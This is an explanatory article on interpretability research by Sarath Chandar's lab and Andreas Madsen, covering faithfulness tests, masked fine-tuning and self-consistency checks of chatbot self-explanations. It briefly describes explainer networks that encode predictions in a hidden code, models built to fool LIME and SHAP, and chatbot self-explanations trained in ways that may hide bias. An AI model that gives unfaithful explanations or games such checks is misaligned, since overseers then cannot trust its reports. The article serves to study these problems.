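# Sarath Chandar's lab at Polytechnique Montréal and Mila and its work on interpretability

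## Chandar's lab and the problem of faithful explanations

Sarath Chandar is an associate professor at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, where he leads the Chandar Research Lab. He is also a core academic member of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. Mila's page *Sarath Chandar* lists lifelong learning first among his interests. This is the study of systems that keep learning without losing earlier abilities. Two public chairs pay for much of his work. He has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2020, and CIFAR's page *Sarath Chandar* records a renewal in 2025. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, uses these chairs to fund long-term research and student training. Each term lasts five years, according to Brooks (2025), *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem*. Chandar also became Canada Research Chair in Lifelong Machine Learning in August 2023,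 as Mila reported in *Professor Sarath Chandar appointed Canada Research Chair*. That post brings $120,000 a year for five years, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts*.

The lab's work on interpretability, the study of how to explain a model to people in terms they understand, grew out of Andreas Madsen's doctorate. Madsen was a student there from September 2020 to December 2024, according to Chandar Lab's *Publications by Andreas Madsen*, with Siva Reddy of McGill University as co-supervisor. In the acknowledgements to the thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), Madsen recalls that neither supervisor knew much about interpretability at the start. Madsen had worried about interpretability since 2015, after helping to build a prototype search engine for recruiters and noticing that nothing stopped a recruiter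 from choosing candidates out of prejudice.

### True explanations and convincing ones

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An importance measure is an explanation that scores or ranks each token by how much it mattered to a prediction. One simple measure takes the derivative of p(c | x), the probability that the model assigns to class c given the text x, with respect to the numbers that represent each token. A token gets a high score when the derivative is large, which means that a small change to the token would change the probability a lot.

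An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Its plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is faithful.

In hiring software, an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Madsen cites documented cases of discrimination in which a system favoured "Chess club member" in a résumé and marked down "Women's Chess Club member". A faithful importance measure would give "Women's" a high score, and someone would notice. An unfaithful measure might instead highlight "two years' experience", for a job that asked for five, even though the software rejected the candidate because of "Women's". This would do more harm than giving no explanation, because the recruiter would find the rejection sensible, miss the bias and trust the software more than before.

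Asking people to mark explanations right or wrong doesn't measure faithfulness, because they would be judging plausibility. Nobody can read the true reason for a prediction from a network's millions or billions of parameters, so there is no known correct answer to compare an explanation with. An importance measure might do no better than picking words at random and still look as authoritative as a faithful one.

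### What the survey found

Madsen's doctorate began with a survey of the field, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2022. It covers post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for models that weren't designed with explanation in mind. Intrinsic explanations instead come from the model's own architecture. In a decision tree, for instance, the path through the branches is the explanation.

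The survey sorts methods by what they communicate to people. Madsen and colleagues base this on the social scientist Tim Miller's finding that a good explanation picks one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. If every explanation leaves most things out, it is useful to ask what each method includes. They distinguish ten kinds of method, including five that explain a single prediction and one that explains how the model treats a whole class of outputs.

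| What the method communicates | Question it answers | How well researchers could test its faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Which tokens mattered most? | Badly. They disagreed on how to measure it |
| Adversarial examples | What small change would break the prediction? | Easily. The prediction must change while the correct answer stays the same |
| Influential examples | Which training examples shaped the prediction? | Fairly well. Mislabel a tenth of the training data and see whether the method finds it. Nobody had used this test on language tasks |
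| Counterfactuals | What would count as an opposite example? | With difficulty. The example must suit both human judgement and the model's behaviour |
| Natural language | How would a sentence explain the prediction? | They rarely tried. The people who write the sample explanations cannot see into the model |
| Concepts | How does an abstract idea, such as gender, affect a class? | They had no established test |

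The other four describe the model as a whole: how it relates words to one another, which examples represent it best, what linguistic information it uses, and what general rules summarise it. The kinds range roughly from concrete to abstract. More abstract explanations, such as a sentence in plain English, are easier to follow than concrete ones, such as a row of highlighted tokens, but they can also be less faithful to what the model did.

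The survey is fairly damning about how researchers validate explanations. Madsen and colleagues borrow three standards from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Researchers can test an explanation in its real setting (do more patients survive?), test whether people can use it, or test whether it reflects the model, which is faithfulness. Real-setting tests are slow and specific, and researchers in language processing rarely run them. Tests with people are cheaper, yet some researchers replace the people with a simulation. In one case, the task was to spot the odd word out in a group. The researchers used distance to pick the group, then used a distance formula instead of people to find the odd word.

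LIME, a popular importance measure, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple linear model to them, whose weights become the scores. In a trial by its inventors, 89% of people picked the better of two classifiers when LIME had chosen the examples they saw, compared with 75% when the examples were chosen at random. This showed that people could use LIME. To test whether its scores were faithful, the inventors ran it on models such as logistic regression, where the weights supply a known right answer. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't show whether LIME is faithful on a neural network, where no such answer exists. LIME and its relative SHAP can also be deceived. Because they rely on altered inputs, a developer can build a model that behaves well on altered inputs and discriminates on real ones. A firm could use this method to hide what its software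 did with "Women's".

Even so, the survey suggested that post-hoc methods could have more influence than intrinsic models if researchers could make them accurate, because they are much easier to adapt. It mainly called for agreement on what a faithfulness test should require.

### The case for a new paradigm

Three years later, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) took a different tone in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, arguing that neither the post-hoc nor the intrinsic approach has been fruitful. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University joined the survey's three authors on this position paper. They treat the two approaches as paradigms in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning achievements that give a community its problems and solutions for a time. The paper opens with Newton's particle theory of light and Huygens's wave theory, which later physics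 reconciled. This example is very weak evidence about neural networks, so the paper's case has to rest on the premises that follow.

The argument for explaining a model's decisions, rather than just measuring whether it treats groups equally, is that a fairness metric catches only the attributes somebody thought to measure. Even comparing men with women requires a company to know which applicants are which, and most countries heavily regulate the collection of such data. Unforeseen biases are harder to measure. The paper cites investigations by Fuller and colleagues, who found a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience when it needed people to type patient data into a computer. Elsewhere, applicants for a clerk's job lost out because they had not mentioned floor-buffing. Lists of protected attributes don't include experience like this, so a metric can measure the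 harm only after someone has spotted the problem. The premise that metrics miss some biases seems right, but these cases came to light through investigations of hiring, so they don't show whether an importance measure would have caught them.

Madsen and colleagues argue that even intrinsic models usually provide explanations of only part of how they work, and their main example is attention. In the older networks they discuss, a recurrent network reads the tokens in order, carrying information forward, and produces an intermediate vector for each position. The attention layer then takes a weighted sum of those vectors. Researchers can see the weights directly and often read them as token importance. But the vector at "Club" may already contain information from "Women's", two words earlier, so a high weight on "Club" need not mean that the word "Club" mattered.

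Neural module networks have a similar gap. They answer a question by assembling a short, readable program, such as find-max-num(filter(find())). But each function in the program is itself a neural network, and little guarantees that the one labelled "filter" actually filters items out.

The case against post-hoc methods rests on their record. Researchers propose an importance measure, others show that it is unfaithful, and a new proposal follows. Measures with equal claims to faithfulness disagree about the same prediction. A measure's faithfulness also depends on the model and the task, which defeats the purpose of a general method. Probing, which checks whether a model's internal representations correlate with linguistic properties such as parts of speech, followed the same pattern. It produced a subfield devoted to the language model BERT, but researchers then found equally high correlations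 with untrained models or randomised data.

Some theoretical work suggests that faithful post-hoc importance measures may be impossible. The position paper doesn't rely on this work, and acknowledges that nobody can prove a great post-hoc method will never be found. Its better argument is that without some guarantee, nobody could recognize such a method if it were found.

The proposal is to combine one belief from each side. The intrinsic side holds that a model will not be explainable unless somebody designs it to be, and the post-hoc side prefers general-purpose networks, which perform well and which companies already use. Both beliefs can be true if the design happens in training. Developers would optimise an ordinary network so that explanations of it become trustworthy, without constraining its architecture.

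### Learning to explain, and how it goes wrong

The paper names three directions that fit this description. Faithfulness measurable models are trained so that anyone can check an explanation of them with little computation. Self-explaining models write an explanation alongside each answer, as chatbots do. Learning to explain faithfully means training the model so that an outside explanation method describes it accurately.

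Early versions of learning to explain used two networks. An explainer received the whole text and selected a few tokens, and a predictor made the decision from those tokens. Developers trained the two networks together and rewarded correct answers. The approach is appealing because if the predictor gets the answer right from five words, its decision ought to be based on those words.

They may not be, because the explainer has the full résumé and can work out the answer itself, then encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could select "the" for every candidate to reject and "and" for every candidate to accept. Joint training would tune the predictor to that code, so accuracy would be excellent even though the selected words explained nothing. The explainer, which is another black box, would be making the real decision. As Madsen and colleagues report, Jethani and colleagues pointed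 out in 2021 that explainers often do learn to encode the prediction.

One fix is to train the two networks separately so that they can't develop a shared code. The explainer may still produce unfaithful explanations for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in its training data. In 2023, Bhalla and colleagues instead dropped the explainer network. They used an algorithm to remove the features that the prediction doesn't need, and trained the predictor to work with the remaining ones.

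Both repairs face a harder problem. Training can only maximise something that developers have written as a formula, and the formula for faithfulness is usually a relaxed approximation. The whole direction depends on that approximation, because a poor one would produce explanations that score well but mislead, which is roughly the problem post-hoc methods already had. Madsen and colleagues recognise this danger and ask for a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that applies to every method within a category of explanation. They describe all three directions as ideas for now.

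### Does the argument hold?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who defends intrinsic models, would reject the second step of the argument. According to the paper, she holds that black-box models are too risky for serious decisions because nobody can ever explain them faithfully, and that transparent models need not perform worse. In the thesis, Madsen quotes her list of harms, which includes people wrongly denied parole and pollution models that rated dangerous air as safe to breathe.

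The position paper concedes that the trade-off between transparency and performance need not arise in practice. But it argues that companies buy general-purpose models off the shelf and usually lack the staff to build transparent ones. Rudin's side can reply that companies should change this practice, and that laws requiring explanations may force them to.

The objection about partial explanation is a good one against some intrinsic models, such as attention and neural module networks, but it doesn't apply to a small decision tree, where every step can be inspected. The paper's only argument against trees is that they are not competitive, and it offers no comparison. That is easy to believe for résumés and other free text, since pretrained language models are so much better at reading. But the paper does not weaken Rudin's case where a parole score is calculated from a short table of facts.

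Madsen and colleagues mention that the two older approaches may be complementary, with intrinsic explanations used for critical decisions and post-hoc explanations used where somebody can check the result. In drug discovery, an importance measure might suggest that a certain stretch of a genome produces a certain protein, and a laboratory can then test the suggestion. An unfaithful explanation would waste an experiment. The rejected chess player can't test an explanation this way. This division of labour is attractive, and the paper's best argument against it is that companies ignore it and use post-hoc explanations for loans and insurance too. But that is a problem with practice, and a firmer rule about where post-hoc methods belong would address it without a new paradigm.

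The paper also gives only one short paragraph to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which parts of a network do what. It presents this work as a source of scientific understanding that may not bear directly on practical tasks. Most of the work is post-hoc by the paper's definitions, since researchers dissect models after training. But its evidence differs in kind from an importance score, because a researcher who claims that certain neurons copy text can interfere with those neurons and see whether the copying stops. The failures of importance measures and probes don't settle whether such claims will hold up, and a survey of paradigms should have addressed that question.

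Mechanistic researchers have since run into the faithfulness problem in their own work. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) examines transcoders, simplified stand-ins for a layer of a network. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time so that people can follow the computation. The worry is that a transcoder could match the layer's output while computing it differently, as two sorting algorithms can reach the same result by different steps.

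Olah, who works at Anthropic, built a case small enough to check by hand. The original network computes absolute values using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on ordinary data recovered almost exactly those two pieces. When Olah made one data point recur in about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised that point and produced the memorised answer. The original network treats the point like any other, so someone who trusted the transcoder would have wrongly concluded that the network had memorised it.

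Memorising a frequent input lets the transcoder handle it with fewer active features, so the pressure for simplicity is part of the cause. Olah found that penalising differences between the two systems' derivatives removed the false feature but slightly distorted some others. He calls the note very preliminary, and a toy example cannot show how often this happens in large models. It does establish that matching outputs is not enough to make an explanation faithful, even one layer at a time.

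Researchers also dispute whether explanations of image models are faithful. Concept-based methods explain a classification through parts that people can name, such as the headlight or tyre of a car. To measure whether such an explanation is faithful, researchers have to combine the concepts back into a prediction and compare it with the model's. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that earlier researchers had used elaborate functions for this step, in one case a small neural network, so a high score could reflect the function more than the explanation. They used a simple linear combination instead and added a sanity check that the score should fall when random concepts replace the original ones. Of the measures they compared, only theirs passed. By that measure, many visually compelling explanations were unfaithful.

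Kumar and Ahuja also reject the popular shortcut of deleting the supposedly important concepts and measuring how much the model's performance suffers. It is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting neighbouring ones. An image with a grey patch over the headlight may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may mean little. The same objection applies to deleting words from a résumé, but it is much weaker if the model was trained on texts with words missing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had already trained models that way.

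## Building models whose explanations can be checked

Their method starts from a test called the erasure metric, which masks tokens by replacing them with a special symbol that hides them from the model. If an importance measure has found the tokens that matter, masking them should hurt the model's performance more than masking the same number of random tokens. The test can be run without knowing the true explanation. An auditor of hiring software could mask the top-ranked words in one copy of a batch of résumés and the same number of random words in another, then check which copy led to more wrong decisions.

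An ordinary classifier isn't trained on masked text, so its performance may drop only because the input is unfamiliar. This can ruin the test. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that a standard removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched a known right answer.

Even models trained with the mask symbol have this problem. A masked language model such as RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words, but developers usually hide only 12% to 15% of the words in a text, while an erasure test can hide up to 100%. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on one task, normally with complete texts.

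### Retraining after each round of masking

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an improved test of explanations for image models. Researchers remove the allegedly important pixels from the whole dataset, train a new model on what remains, and measure how well it does. Because the new model is trained on damaged images, they are normal inputs for it. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Nicholas Meade, Vaibhav Adlakha and Siva Reddy adapted ROAR to text and fixed a weakness in it. Chandar was not involved in this paper, which was published at a conference in 2022.

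ROAR's weakness shows up whenever a text gives the same information twice. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier can predict a positive label from "great" alone, so a faithful importance measure would rank "great" first and might give "liked" a low score. ROAR masks "great" and then continues down the original ranking, perhaps to "movie". The retrained model can still use "liked" to classify the review correctly, so a faithful explanation looks worthless. Recursive ROAR recomputes the explanation after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful measure ranks that word first and the next round masks it.

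Madsen and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data in which only 4 of 16 numbers carried information about the answer, and all 4 carried the same information. Recursive ROAR gave the same result as removing the numbers in the known correct order, and plain ROAR did worse.

They then used eight datasets to test four importance measures: attention, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradient, which averages gradients at many points between an empty input and the real one. They ran the tests on RoBERTa and an older recurrent network. They left attention out of the RoBERTa tests because RoBERTa has many sets of attention weights and there is no agreed way to turn them into one ranking.

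No measure was best everywhere, because faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradient scored −13.9% with the recurrent network and 56.7% with RoBERTa, on a scale where zero means no better than random. With RoBERTa, it was the best measure on film reviews and the worst on bAbI, a set of artificial reading puzzles. Integrated gradient also takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, which these results rarely justified. Attention was among the best measures on most of the datasets, although several earlier researchers had called it unfaithful.

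Retraining takes a lot of computation, because researchers must train a new model for every point on the curve, for each importance measure and each repetition. It also leaks the correct answers, because researchers compute each explanation for the correct answer. They do this because masking the evidence for a wrong answer would help the model. Suppose the measure marks "bad" as important in negative reviews. Researchers mask it there, but it remains in positive reviews that say "not bad at all". A retrained model can learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive, so its performance may improve as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

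The worst problem for an auditor is that the scores describe a family of retrained models. A company could learn how faithful the gradient tends to be for RoBERTa on résumés and still not know whether it is faithful for the model that rejected the chess player.

### Fine-tuning on masked text

All these problems come from retraining. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) avoided retraining by fine-tuning the model once to handle masked tokens, which produces a faithfulness measurable model (FMM).

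The change to training is small. Half of the examples in each batch stay complete, which preserves ordinary performance. For each of the others, the program picks a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and masks roughly that share of the tokens at random, so the model gets used to missing words. The test doesn't retrain the model, so the model can't learn from the pattern of masked words, which closes the leak. A company can also test the same model it deploys.

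Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa base (125 million parameters) and large (355 million) on 16 classification datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. Masked fine-tuning did not reduce average performance on complete texts, and it improved performance on some tasks. They also tested the models with every word masked. This leaves only the length of the text, so a model should do at least as well as always choosing the most common answer. Models with masked fine-tuning reached that baseline, but those with ordinary fine-tuning fell below it, which is clear evidence that they did not handle masked text properly.

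The average behind the claim of no lost performance leaves out runs that failed to converge. Training the large model was unstable on two of the bAbI tasks, for up to three of the five seeds. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to standard settings that weren't designed for artificial puzzles, and expect tuning to help. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Masked fine-tuning also needed roughly twice as many passes through the data.

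A developer has to choose the method before training, so it cannot test explanations of a model that already exists. This restriction is fairly mild for models this small, since the longest fine-tuning job for RoBERTa-base took under seven hours on a single graphics processor and a team could run it again. It is much more serious for a company that rents access to somebody else's model.

### Checking that masked text is familiar

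Random masking in training does not guarantee that the model can handle masks chosen by an explanation. Masks based on an importance measure might remove every adjective and nothing else, which random masking would rarely do. Comparing the two kinds of masking doesn't solve this problem either. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), for example, tested models that combine several kinds of data and found that masking the top-ranked 5% to 30% of features hurt performance more than masking random ones. That gap is evidence of faithfulness only if the models handle both kinds of masking equally well.

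Madsen and colleagues therefore added MaSF, a statistical test that Matan and colleagues had developed for image models. It uses activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes a text. MaSF first runs the model on validation texts, masked at random as in training, and records each unit's largest activation across the tokens. It then runs the model on test texts masked according to an explanation. For each unit, it calculates a p-value, which is low if few validation texts produced such an extreme activation.

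A network has thousands of units, so some will look unusual by chance. Simes's method corrects for this. It sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by N/i, and keeps the smallest result. With p-values of 0.01, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the products are 0.04, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, so the combined value is 0.04. MaSF combines the units in each layer this way, then combines the layers with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of their p-values. At each stage, it compares the result with those for the validation texts. It then applies Simes's method once more to get one p-value for the whole test set, and classifies the set as out of distribution if that value is below 0.05.

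The masked texts passed the test in almost every case after masked fine-tuning, but not consistently after ordinary fine-tuning. A few datasets, including one bAbI task, failed at 100% masking even after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, since very few validation texts have nearly every token masked, and note that the models still performed as expected in those cases.

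Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test starts from the assumption that the texts are in distribution and looks for evidence against it, so it cannot prove that they are, as the authors acknowledge. It may also miss out-of-distribution texts whose largest activations look normal. The authors call for more tests of this sort. Still, earlier researchers who used erasure metrics had mostly assumed, without checking, that their inputs were in distribution.

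### From two curves to one score

To score an importance measure, the program masks the 10% of tokens ranked most important, recomputes the explanation on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. It records the model's performance at every step, then does the same with random masking. The further performance falls below the random-masking results, the more faithful the explanation.

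Masking tokens in large steps can make an importance measure look less faithful than it is. In the Recursive ROAR experiments, Madsen and colleagues used integrated gradient to choose which tokens to mask in patients' health records. When they masked 10% of the tokens at once, about 51 tokens, RoBERTa's performance at detecting diabetes fell to 65%. When they masked one token at a time, it fell to 55% after only ten tokens.

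The area between the curves (ACU) turns the comparison into a number. Let xᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, bᵢ the performance with random masking, and pᵢ the performance with masking by the explanation. Then:

ACU = Σ ½ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) [(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)]

The relative version, RACU, divides this by the area that an ideal explanation would achieve if it brought performance down at once to e, the level at 100% masking:

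RACU = ACU / Σ ½ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) [(bᵢ − e) + (bᵢ₊₁ − e)]

Here is an invented example with five steps:

| Share of tokens masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking (b) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Masking by the explanation (p) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b − p | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| b − e | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each step is 0.25 wide, and the formula counts the two end columns at half weight. ACU is 0.25 × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.10. The normaliser is 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.20, so RACU is 50%. An explanation no better than random would score about zero.

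### How faithful the explanations were

Madsen and colleagues compared nine importance measures. Some use gradients, and others mask tokens directly. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records how much the output changes. Beam search looks for the most damaging order in which to mask the tokens. At each step, it tries masking each remaining token and keeps the ten best partial orders.

These are most of the results for RoBERTa-base on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. "Absolute" measures rank tokens by the size of their effect, while "signed" measures separate the tokens that support an answer from those that count against it.

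| Importance measure | ACU | RACU | RACU under Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2% | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 7.1% | 23.5% | 18.6% |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7% | −12.2% | – |
| Integrated gradient, absolute | 13.7% | 45.3% | 32.9% |
| Integrated gradient, signed | 31.8% | 105.6% | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6% | 54.9% | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6% | 171.3% | – |
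| Beam search, signed | 56.4% | 187.3% | – |

Scores above 100% are possible because the normaliser wrongly assumes that a model can do no worse than it does with every word masked. In a positive review that reads "The acting is wonderful but the plot is dull", an absolute measure masks both "wonderful" and "dull" early, so the model has to guess. A signed measure masks "wonderful" and leaves "dull", so the model wrongly calls the review negative. Across many reviews, accuracy drops below chance. If the explanation curve in the invented example were 0.90, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, ACU would be 0.35 and RACU 175%. A score of 171.3% therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is better than perfect. ACU avoids the faulty normaliser, but it cannot be used to compare different models.

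The paper's conclusion that masking-based measures are consistently the most faithful holds up well for signed measures, but not for absolute ones. On SST2, leave-one-out scored 171.3% in its signed form but 54.9% in its absolute form, not far above integrated gradient. On health records used to classify anemia, absolute leave-one-out scored only 49.2%, below the plain gradient's 62.1%.

Beam search has a different problem. It optimises the same quantity that is used to score it. Madsen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because if measuring faithfulness takes little computation, a program can search for the most faithful explanation, which makes the model indirectly explainable. That is reasonable if one accepts the erasure metric as the definition of importance, but the high score is not independent evidence that the definition is right, and the search will miss anything the metric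 misses. Beam search is also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Madsen and colleagues could not run it on four datasets with long texts, including both sets of health records. It isn't guaranteed to find the best order either, and signed leave-one-out beat it on a set of yes-or-no questions, 323.1% to 261.4%.

The last column of the table could be read as evidence that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. On the hardest bAbI task, integrated gradient scored −27.9% under Recursive ROAR and 100.9% with the new method. It came last on all three bAbI tasks under Recursive ROAR, but scored slightly higher than the plain gradient on each of them with the new method. Some of the earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the task may therefore have come from the leak.

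But the comparison is imperfect because both the models and the metric changed. An obvious control would be measuring faithfulness on the same models without masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues did not do this, because masked text would then be out of distribution, making the measurement invalid. That is a fair reason, but the claim about gradients still has no direct test. The argument is stronger for leave-one-out, which itself uses masking and so needs a model that can handle masked text.

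Zheng and colleagues provide some outside support for the idea. They also fine-tune a model on randomly masked inputs, but their test removes no more of an input than the maximum masked during fine-tuning. To check their metric, they added increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, so they knew how the resulting versions should rank. Their metric recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did on images, time series and text. However, they fine-tune a surrogate model for the evaluation, so the measured model again differs from the deployed one unless a company deploys the surrogate.

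### Models that generate text

The 2024 experiments cover only masked language models that classify text. Most chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they are trained to predict the next token, without mask symbols. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masks to the input during training, or telling the model in words that some text has been redacted, but leave this to later work.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how often masked sentences are out of distribution for a chat model, with and without fine-tuning on the task. A masked sentence counted as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For Gemma-2b-instruct, a small chat model, this was true of 93.3% to 98.5% of masked film-review sentences, depending on the importance measure. For a version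 of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, it was true of at most 0.5%. This is puzzling because ordinary fine-tuning had not been enough for RoBERTa, but the two tests measure different things. A model may assign a text a typical probability and still process it in an unusual way.

They propose replacing masks with natural text. A second model, the editor, rewrites the words that an importance measure ranks highest until the first model's answer changes, starting with 10% of the tokens and stopping at 50%. The fewer words it has to rewrite, the more faithful the measure. For the fine-tuned Gemma on film reviews, one editor had to rewrite an average of 33.5% of the tokens with a gradient measure, 44.6% with random choices and 45.7% with integrated gradient, so integrated gradient was no better than random. The edited sentences stay fluent. The result depends partly on how good the editor is, but this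 is less of a concern because two other editors gave similar figures.

Madsen has since helped build masking into a generative model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. Such a model learns by restoring masked text, at masking rates from 0% to 100%, so its ordinary training already resembles the masked half of the 2024 method. To score an input token's importance, the program masks the token and measures how much the model's score for the output falls. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because Steerling-8B also has other features meant to make it interpretable, this comparison cannot isolate masking's effect on performance.

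Madsen and colleagues now split faithfulness into two conditions. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the changes used to test an explanation. Agreement requires that the explanation's scores predict the effect of those changes within a set tolerance. Training on masks helps with validity but doesn't guarantee agreement. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking either "great" or "liked" alone may change little, so both words get low scores. Masking both could still change the model's answer, an effect the scores would badly underestimate even though they were exactly right for each word alone.

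Valid erasure tests may also be harder to achieve than training on masked text suggests. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that extra mask symbols worsened the performance of LLaDA, another family of diffusion language models, even though these models learn from masked text. Further fine-tuning reduced the effect but slightly lowered performance. A mask can evidently influence such a model in ways other than hiding a word, and an erasure test would count both effects as the importance of the missing word.

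## Testing what language models say about their own decisions

A company that rents access to a chatbot usually can't retrain it on masked text, and may not see the probabilities behind its answers. But the company can ask the chatbot why it rejected a candidate. A language model's explanation of its own output is called a self-explanation. Chatbots often give these explanations without being asked, and people tend to find them convincing.

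Self-explanations could plausibly be faithful. Earlier researchers often trained a second model to write the explanations, but a chatbot uses the same weights to produce both the answer and the explanation. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) raise the possibility that this lets the model simulate its own decision while explaining it. They read a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues as showing that language models are poor at modelling themselves, but the study mainly found that larger models could often judge whether their own answers were right.

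The way chatbots are trained gives a reason to doubt what they say about their own decisions. Developers tune them partly on people's choices between responses. As Madsen points out in the thesis, those people don't know how the model works, so they can only reward explanations that seem right. They also prefer explanations that sound fair, so training could produce explanations that hide a model's biases.

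*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares language models with split-brain patients. In these patients, the half of the brain that handles language has no access to the real cause of actions that the other half started, and it invents reasons for them. The comparison shows that people can explain their actions fluently without knowing why they acted, but it isn't evidence about language models.

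### Asking the model twice

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy studied only explanations that imply something testable about the model's behaviour. They asked the model for an explanation, then ran the model again to see whether it behaved as the explanation implied. They applied this self-consistency check to three kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What the model must write | When it passes |
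|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | An edited text that would get the opposite answer | The edited text gets that answer |
| Feature attribution | A list of the words without which nobody could answer | The answer is "unknown" once a program hides those words |
| Redaction | The text with those words already hidden | The answer is "unknown" |

In one example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. The user then asked for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer, and the model replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". In a new chat, the model accepted the edited résumé, so the explanation passed the test.

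The second run needs a new chat because the model might otherwise accept the résumé only because the user had just asked for an acceptable one. The other two kinds need the "unknown" option because without it, a model with all the evidence hidden would have to guess, and the guess would look like a decision. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for numerical scores of its confidence and of each word's importance. The scores were badly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to classify texts with missing information. Madsen and colleagues made use of that tendency. Their check is a form of the erasure metric that needs only written replies, though it gives each explanation a pass or a fail instead of a graded score.

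In one example from their appendix, a reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains that it seems to take place in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Llama 2 70B correctly classified the review as negative.

The prompt for the counterfactual included an instruction to make as few edits as possible, but the model wrote an almost entirely new review, which praised the film as thrilling and a must-see. In a new chat, the model classified the new review as positive, so the counterfactual passed. But a reader comparing the two reviews would learn very little about which words had made the first one negative.

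For feature attribution, the model listed "awful" and "worst". It still classified the review as negative with both words hidden, so the explanation failed. That judgment is rather harsh, because the two words may well have mattered most, and the review still contained complaints about the setting and the accent.

In the redaction, the model hid "America", "Irish" and part of Kelly's name but left "awful" and "worst" visible. The answer was negative again. Both failures count equally in the results, although the list of words was far closer to a sensible explanation than the redaction.

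### Results for the models of 2023

The experiments covered five open chat models from 2023, now mainly of historical interest: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The models classified 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, solved 1,000 bAbI-1 puzzles, answered 600 multiple-choice questions about stories in MCTest, and judged whether one text follows from another for 277 pairs in RTE.

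Madsen and colleagues tried six wordings of each request on Llama 2 70B. They asked the question neutrally, as what "you" would answer, or as what "a human" would answer, and combined each version with two ways of describing the edit. They used only the standard wording for the other models.

They kept only the items that a model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass by returning the review unchanged when asked for a negative version. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes the model's mistakes, which are the decisions a rejected candidate most needs explained. It also gave each model a different set of items, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

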